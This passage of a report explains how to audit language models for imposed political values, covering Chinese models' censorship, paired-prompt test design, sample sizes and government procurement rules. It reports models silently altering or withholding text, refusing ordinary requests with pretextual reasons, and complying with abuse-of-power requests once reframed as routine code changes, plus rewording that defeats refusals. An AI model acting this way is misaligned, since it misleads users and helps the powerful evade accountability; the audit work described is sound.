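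A comparison between languages alone would have missed this. DeepSeek V4 Pro's English answers about China were already very favourable, so its Chinese answers were more favourable only 59% of the time, which looks like a small bias. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares models within the same language, and V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English.

Even this does not prove that the state controls the model, because training mainly on Chinese text might produce English answers favourable to the state without the company intending it. Proving control requires other evidence, such as the rules for Chinese developers and differences between copies of the same model.

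A model that criticises China on request is not necessarily independent either. Grok 4 Fast refused none of the Board's requests for flyers and limericks, but two related models, Grok 4 and Grok 4.3, were among those that described China's leaders and institutions more favourably when asked in Chinese.

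## How to audit a model for imposed political values

Whether a model criticises Xi Jinping is poor evidence of who shaped it, so an audit for imposed values needs more than a list of provocative questions. The auditor has to connect a pattern in the model's answers to someone who would benefit from it, and rule out more ordinary explanations such as caution, gaps in its knowledge and chance.

### Starting from somebody's interest

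Before testing anything, the auditor should write down who might have imposed a constraint, what they would gain and which requests it would affect. Otherwise, almost any difference between two sets of answers can look like bias. King, Pan and Roberts did this for platforms by setting out two theories that made different predictions about whether censors would delete posts about riots that supported the government.

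Suppose an international labour charity wants to use an open-weight Chinese model to help workers write leaflets, but suspects that it will be less helpful to workers in China. The Chinese state has an interest in stopping strikes from spreading, and a developer that fears penalties may have trained the model to avoid the subject. This theory predicts that the model will give less help with a leaflet about unpaid wages when the factory is in China, but will help as usual with one about the factory's football tournament.

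If the charity's staff think up the test cases, they will probably choose subjects they have already heard the model censors, and the problem will look bigger than it is. Pan and Xu took most of their subjects from records that other people had compiled. The charity could likewise draw 130 labour disputes at random from an archive of deleted posts.

Such an archive covers only what platforms deleted in the past, so it may miss subjects on which the state relies more on promoting its own account than on deleting posts. For example, an auditor who worked only from deleted posts about Chinese towns would not have asked about the atrocities in Bucha, Ukraine. UnderReported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* describes an Estonian test in which DeepSeek was vague about those atrocities and volunteered that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue".

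### Pairs, controls and languages

For each dispute, the charity writes a minimal pair of requests. In one version, workers at a shoe factory in Dongguan want a leaflet about unpaid wages, and in the other the factory is in Haiphong, Vietnam. Vietnam is a better comparison than Japan because, like China, it restricts independent organising, so concern for the workers' safety is less likely to explain a difference in the model's responses.

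A fictional town is a useful third setting. Liu and colleagues tested whether refusal rates for foreign and fictional places were within 10 percentage points of each other, and found good evidence that they were (p = 0.004). This is stronger evidence of similarity than failing to find a difference, which could easily happen with a small sample.

Every wage leaflet also needs an apolitical control, such as a leaflet inviting the same workers to a football tournament. If the model refuses both leaflets for Dongguan but neither for Haiphong, it is avoiding Chinese factories or Chinese crowds, and the theory about strikes is wrong or incomplete.

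The charity should run everything in Chinese as well as English, since Chinese models deflect more in Chinese. A third language can show whether a change is specific to Chinese or happens whenever the user switches from English. Liu and colleagues used French in some of their tests, and CAISI used Spanish and Arabic. Kimi K2 Thinking repeated even fewer of the Communist Party's talking points in Spanish and Arabic than it did in English.

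### How many prompts are enough

Suppose the model really refuses 30% of the wage requests set in Vietnam and 50% of those set in China. The number of prompts the charity needs in each group is

*n* = (1.96 × √(2 × *m* × (1 − *m*)) + 0.84 × √(*a* × (1 − *a*) + *b* × (1 − *b*)))² / (*a* − *b*)²

where *a* and *b* are the two refusal rates and *m* is their average. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the charity an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With rates of 0.3 and 0.5, *n* is 93, or 186 prompts in all. A smaller difference needs far more. To tell 30% from 40%, the charity would need 356 prompts per group.

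The formula treats all the prompts as independent. Minimal pairs can reduce the number needed, because each dispute serves as its own comparison. If the model refused only the Chinese version in 25% of pairs and only the Vietnamese version in 5%, about 57 pairs would be enough. But the charity cannot know those rates beforehand, so planning for 93 pairs is safer.

Controls again increase the number of prompts needed, because the charity now wants to know whether the gap in refusal rates between China and Vietnam is larger for wages than for football, and chance affects all four rates. If the model refuses 10% of football leaflets in both countries, the charity needs about 126 prompts of each kind, which is why it drew 130 disputes.

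It may seem easier to write 19 prompts for each country and send each one five times, which gives 95 replies per group. But if the model always responds to a given prompt in the same way, the last four replies add nothing. Asking one voter the same question 93 times is not a poll of 93 voters. More generally, *k* prompts sent *r* times each are worth

*k* × *r* / (1 + (*r* − 1) × *c*)

independent prompts, where *c* is the correlation between replies to the same prompt. If *c* is 0.8, the 95 replies are worth about 23 prompts, and the charity would detect the difference between 30% and 50% only about a quarter of the time. Near-copies cause the same problem. A hundred leaflets that differ only in what the factory makes are close to being one prompt.

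Repeating a prompt still helps measure how consistently a model treats that request. Three runs of each prompt would be reasonable, as long as the charity averages them before comparing countries. The charity should also choose its main comparison in advance rather than report whichever gap turns out largest. Small samples can be badly misleading, as Frank's first round of tests was.

### Scoring the answers

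Refusals are the easiest outcome to count, but counting them doesn't measure whether the workers get a usable leaflet. The charity could list what each leaflet should contain, such as the sum owed, the workers' demand and the time of the meeting, and record how much of it the model supplied. It should separately record whether the model openly refused and whether it gave the official line, because a reply can do well on one measure and badly on another. A leaflet that contains everything on the list may still defeat its purpose if it tells workers to trust the local labour bureau.

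An AI judge can score thousands of replies, but people need to check a sample from each language and country, because an overall accuracy figure can hide errors that affect only one side of the comparison. Suppose the model refuses 30% of requests for both China and Vietnam, but the judge mistakes a tenth of the helpful Chinese leaflets for refusals because they mention legal risks. The audit would then report a refusal rate of 37% for China and 30% for Vietnam.

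Judges also differ in what they count as an answer. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests whether six models treat opposing political views with equal depth and quality, using Claude models as judges. When Anthropic had OpenAI's GPT-5 rescore 250 of the prompts, the two judges disagreed most about Llama 4. According to the *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful but did not engage with the request. Such an answer is a deflection under the definitions used for Chinese models.

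### Versions and dates

The charity should send its prompts both to the developer's own service and to a downloaded copy of the model, which helps to distinguish a filter from a restriction in the weights. With 130 disputes, two countries, two kinds of leaflet, two languages, two versions of the model and three runs, this comes to 6,240 replies.

An audit should then test the finished product, because whoever builds on a model can add instructions. *AuAu* (2026) tested models from the United States, the European Union, Russia and China for authoritarian attitudes, such as submission to authority. A model's origin did not predict its score, but a simple system prompt, the hidden instructions that an operator gives a model, greatly strengthened these attitudes in 15 of 17 models. Removing a slant may be harder than adding one. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*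 reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the Party's "information guidance".

An auditor can also measure how often rewording a request gets past a restriction. Liu and colleagues used software that tried up to 64 versions of each refused request, and it succeeded for 74.5% of those that Chinese models had first refused in English. Most people are far less persistent than the software, so it would be more relevant for the charity to ask real workers to try again after a refusal and count how many succeed.

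Finally, the charity should repeat the test with the same prompts, since companies change their models without notice. It should save complete replies so that it can score old and new ones by the same rules. It should also keep some prompts secret, in case a developer trains its model on the published ones.

### Other imposers and no list of deletions

Researchers have an unusually large record of what China's censors removed. For most others who might impose political values on a model, an auditor must find the topics to test elsewhere.

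| Possible imposer | What it might protect | Source of subjects | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government that punishes insults to its king | The king's reputation | Court cases | The same request about another country's king |
| A company | Its owner | Lawsuits, regulators' findings, critical news reports | The same document with a rival owner's name |
| A developer with a political leaning | A party or cause | Party manifestos, opinion polls | Matching requests from the other side |
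| A business using someone else's model | Its own interests | Its lobbying and public statements | The same model without the business's instructions |

Deletions are better evidence than court cases because they show what somebody suppressed, not just what somebody objected to. Without deletions, the auditor's theory depends more on guesses about motives, so publishing the predictions before testing matters more. A program like the one Rager and colleagues used can also search for refused subjects without a list, but the auditor would then need new prompts to confirm what it found.

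Real people make poor minimal pairs because their conduct differs. If a chatbot is harsher about a rival company's owner than about its own company's, the rival owner may have behaved worse. The auditor can instead give the model the same invented fraud judgment each time, changing only the defendant's name, and ask for a summary. It is better to test several rival owners than one, because the model may treat any one of them differently for an unrelated reason. If the summaries leave out the fraud only when the defendant owns the company that made the model, the facts of the case cannot explain the omission.

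Political leaning is harder to test because matching requests are not always equally reasonable. A request to argue for higher taxes has a fair counterpart in a request to argue for lower ones, but a request to explain why an election was honest may have no equally truthful opposite. An auditor could limit the paired test to questions of value and check factual questions against evidence. An auditor could also use a questionnaire. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) used a psychological scale to look for authoritarian leanings in models. A questionnaire can suggest a leaning where there is no record of censorship, but it does not show whom the model will help or who gave it its opinions.

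### Telling imposition from safety policy

Some restrictions protect both the public and the company. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's help to people developing frontier language models. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted Anthropic's explanation that recent models could accelerate their own development. But the people most affected would include Anthropic's competitors, and users would not be able to see when the limits applied.

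*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a critical review, accepted that the limits affected only 0.03% of queries. It objected that Anthropic had buried the disclosure in a long technical document and presented the limits purely as a safety measure. As a result, it argued, people would now suspect sabotage whenever an answer looked odd. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists a change on 11 June, two days after the release, and notes that an earlier version had described only the initial form of these safeguards. The limits were not a political value, but the dispute shows why a plausible safety reason does not establish whose interest a rule serves.

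The most useful test keeps the danger the same and changes who benefits. A model that declines to give drug doses out of caution should decline them for every comparable drug. If it repeats an encyclopedia article with doses of a heart medicine but refuses a similar one about abortion pills, concern about doses doesn't fully explain the refusal. Likewise, a model with a rule against helping people track their critics should apply it whether the request comes from a minister, a company director or an opposition leader.

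A restriction's breadth also helps distinguish safety rules from political censorship. Explosives safety doesn't require a model to withhold the date of a bombing, but someone who wants to suppress the event has a reason to withhold it. Disclosure matters too, because users who know about a rule can argue with it or choose another model. But disclosure doesn't make a rule fair. China's requirement that AI services uphold the "Core Socialist Values" still imposes values, although it is public.

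Even a clear bias towards the powerful may be unintended. Pattison and colleagues found that models often refuse to help people get around unjust rules, and they compare this with evidence that models will carry out authoritarian instructions. A model that helps an official track protesters but refuses to help a protester avoid tracking favours the official. Yet a developer could produce this bias just by training the model to follow instructions and respect rules. As with Chinese models, proof that somebody imposed the bias on purpose has to come from outside the model, such as from an internal document.

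### The objection that no model is neutral

Someone has to choose a model's training text and decide which answers earn high scores, and even choosing between "riot" and "uprising" can favour one side. On this view, it is not unusual for an auditor to find political values in a model, and the audit only measures how far the model's politics are from the auditor's.

The objection is strongest against tests of framing, which need some standard for what a good answer contains. When Noels and colleagues counted omissions, their standard came from a mostly Western group of models. A test that counts a government's talking points has a similar weakness, because some talking points are true. China greatly reduced poverty, and a model that mentions this is not necessarily repeating propaganda. The auditor should record accuracy separately from agreement with the government.

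The objection has much less force against minimal pairs. The charity only needs to know whether the model gives strikers less help in Dongguan than in Haiphong, not how much help a model ought to give them. Someone could defend that difference, but not by saying that every model has values, because the same model, with the same values, wrote the leaflet for Haiphong.

A general assistant with an undisclosed political slant is a greater problem than a campaign group's chatbot that openly argues the group's case, even if the assistant's slant is milder. Users of the campaign chatbot know that it is not neutral.

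### What independent auditors do now

The best example of repeated testing is AI Watchman, a system from Dai, Lurie and colleagues' *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). They chose 401 topics that the Pew Research Center studies and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages about these topics and translated them into Chinese. Every two weeks, their software prompted OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models to repeat the pages. It also sent the pages to OpenAI's moderation filter, usually once a week.

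| System, summer 2025 | Refused or flagged, all pages | Refused or flagged, Chinese sensitive topics |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |

When a model is asked to repeat an article included in the prompt, lack of knowledge cannot explain a refusal. Testing articles on many topics also provides controls. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat an article on the persecution of Uyghurs and gave its length as the reason, but it repeated more than 380 longer articles.

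The system's main weakness is how it counts refusals. It searches for typical refusal phrases and error codes, so it misses replies that withhold the text without saying so. When DeepSeek replaced a passage about Taiwan with a statement that the island was an "inalienable part of China", the system did not count the reply as a refusal. The phrases also go out of date, and Dai and colleagues needed an almost entirely new list for GPT-5.

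The most striking reported changes involve very few pages. GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% in two weeks in August 2025. Each topic had about ten pages, so the rise came from about four of them. If each page were equally likely to change in either direction, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight. The researchers also tracked hundreds of topics, some of which would jump by chance.

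They ran extra tests on a rise in refusals about abortion, which began at about the time Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion medication. They sent GPT-4.1 the page "History of abortion" 100 more times, and it refused every time. It never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times out of 100, although it had not refused that page in the regular rounds. This is good evidence that the model restricted the subject in September, but weaker evidence of a change, because nobody had sent the pages 100 times in August. The timing also doesn't show that OpenAI was responding to Texas.

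Dai and colleagues estimate that weekly runs would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year for DeepSeek and the two OpenAI models. Many universities could afford that, but repeating every prompt 100 times would cost more than a million dollars. A better plan is to run every prompt once, then repeat only those whose answers seem to have changed, along with some controls.

Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* instead tests whether a model will help people in power abuse that power. In March 2026 Hall gave five models 138 scenarios, including some in which a company wanted to target its critics or mislead inspectors. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, while DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80%. When Hall presented the same kinds of project as routine code changes, all five models almost always complied.

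Refusal counts as a good result in this test, so its scores do not measure freedom from imposed values. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* reports that by 20 July 2026 the test had grown to 20 models, nine levels of difficulty and 103 scenarios withheld from developers. Kimi K3 resisted 90.3% of the time, close to Claude Fable 5's 91.3%. But when Quelle and colleagues asked Kimi K3 for posts critical of China that same month, it seldom wrote faithful versions. A model can refuse to help a dictator and still protect one government from criticism. The blog's figures warrant some caution because it gives Llama 4 Maverick an overall score of 0% but also reports that the model refused every direct request.

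Hall rotated the AI judges so that no model scored its own answers, but as of March had only planned to compare their scores with human ones. The scenarios aren't paired with harmless versions, so a high score could come from good judgement or from refusing anything that mentions surveillance. Another problem is that Anthropic now uses the test to train its models as well as to evaluate them, according to Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, and Hall wants more scenarios that stay secret. Hall also points out that no test of a public model can show what the head of an AI company could do with a private version.

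People disagree about whether models should refuse such requests at all. Hall thinks models need to recognise what they are helping to build, but takes seriously the argument that private companies should not decide which requests from an elected government are acceptable. By that argument, a developer whose model refuses officials' requests is also imposing its values.

### What governments test and buy

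The US government tests Chinese models through CAISI. In its first evaluation of DeepSeek, CAISI treated censorship as a possible risk to developers, consumers and national security. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" answers to politically sensitive questions as the American models did. That ratio could mean 4% against 1% or 80% against 20%, so we can infer little from it about how often a user would get such an answer.

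CAISI's later test of Kimi K2 Thinking follows several of the steps above. It covered four languages, scored the content of answers and included an American model for comparison. But CAISI had expanded its question set since the earlier report, so comparing the two reports' scores cannot establish whether Chinese models became more or less censored. The questions also cover only the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, so a model could repeat every US government claim without affecting its score.

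Publication has been uneven. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department then held back the results for months. The official also praises the speed of a joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3. The main findings of CAISI's April 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro are about how far its abilities lag behind those of the best American models.

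The US government relies mostly on documents from the seller to judge whether a model it buys is politically neutral. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and politically neutral. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a December memo from the White House budget office (OMB), explains how agencies should apply the order. They must ask the seller for the model's acceptable use policy, a summary of how it works, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. A seller can provide all of these without testing the model for political bias.

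Agencies may ask for more, and the optional list is close to a good audit. It includes tests with pairs of political prompts, comparisons across languages, the system prompt, and a description of what the filters block. An agency can also ask about changes made to comply with the rules of any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". This disclosure would be valuable for a Chinese model, but the wording leaves out changes made to satisfy the federal government.

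The memo forbids developers to build in partisan judgements "intentionally", but an outside test can rarely prove intent. It also makes an exception for judgements that the user can readily see. Agencies do not have to apply the requirements to free open-source models, though OMB tells them to check such models before use. Many of the Chinese models in the studies above are free and open-source. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

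Agencies have begun to carry out these instructions. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its own version in May, and the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has proposed a standard contract clause. The first draft, from March 2026, named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of ideological dogma. The June revision removed the phrase but kept the neutrality requirement, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The revision also requires the government to give a seller written notice and a chance to fix a problem before ending the contract and charging the seller the cost. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August, the date of the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

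An audit could also test whether these rules have changed models. A company that wants federal contracts might make its model less favourable to diversity programmes and then sell the same model to everyone. An auditor could ask models from before and after July 2025 for essays for and against such programmes, with essays on an unrelated dispute as controls. A change would fit the theory but not prove it, because public opinion and company policies were also changing. Under the memo's wording, a seller would not have to disclose a change made for this reason.

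### What companies could disclose

The Oversight Board's recommendations would fill that gap because they cover every government. The Board wants AI companies to publish the government requests they receive about model output, explain how they responded, and say how they handle demands that conflict with human rights law. When a legal restriction, company policy or government pressure affects an answer, the Board wants the user to get a notice identifying the restriction and the country. It also asks companies to look for restrictions that models have picked up unintentionally and share what they learn with businesses that build on their models.

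Such disclosures would help auditors find out why a model treats two countries differently, which is the part of the work they do worst. Auditors can detect the difference with prompts, but a published government request could reveal the reason for it. The Board's own test, for example, measured a gap but could not determine its cause.

The notices would be easiest to provide for serving filters, because a company knows which rule a filter has applied. For a restriction in the weights, there may be no identifiable rule to report, and the model's own explanation would be unreliable. The company could instead publish the subjects on which its tests find unusual refusals, along with the prompts, so that outsiders could check them. This would currently be voluntary. Meta has to respond to the Board's recommendations, but the other companies whose models the Board tested do not.
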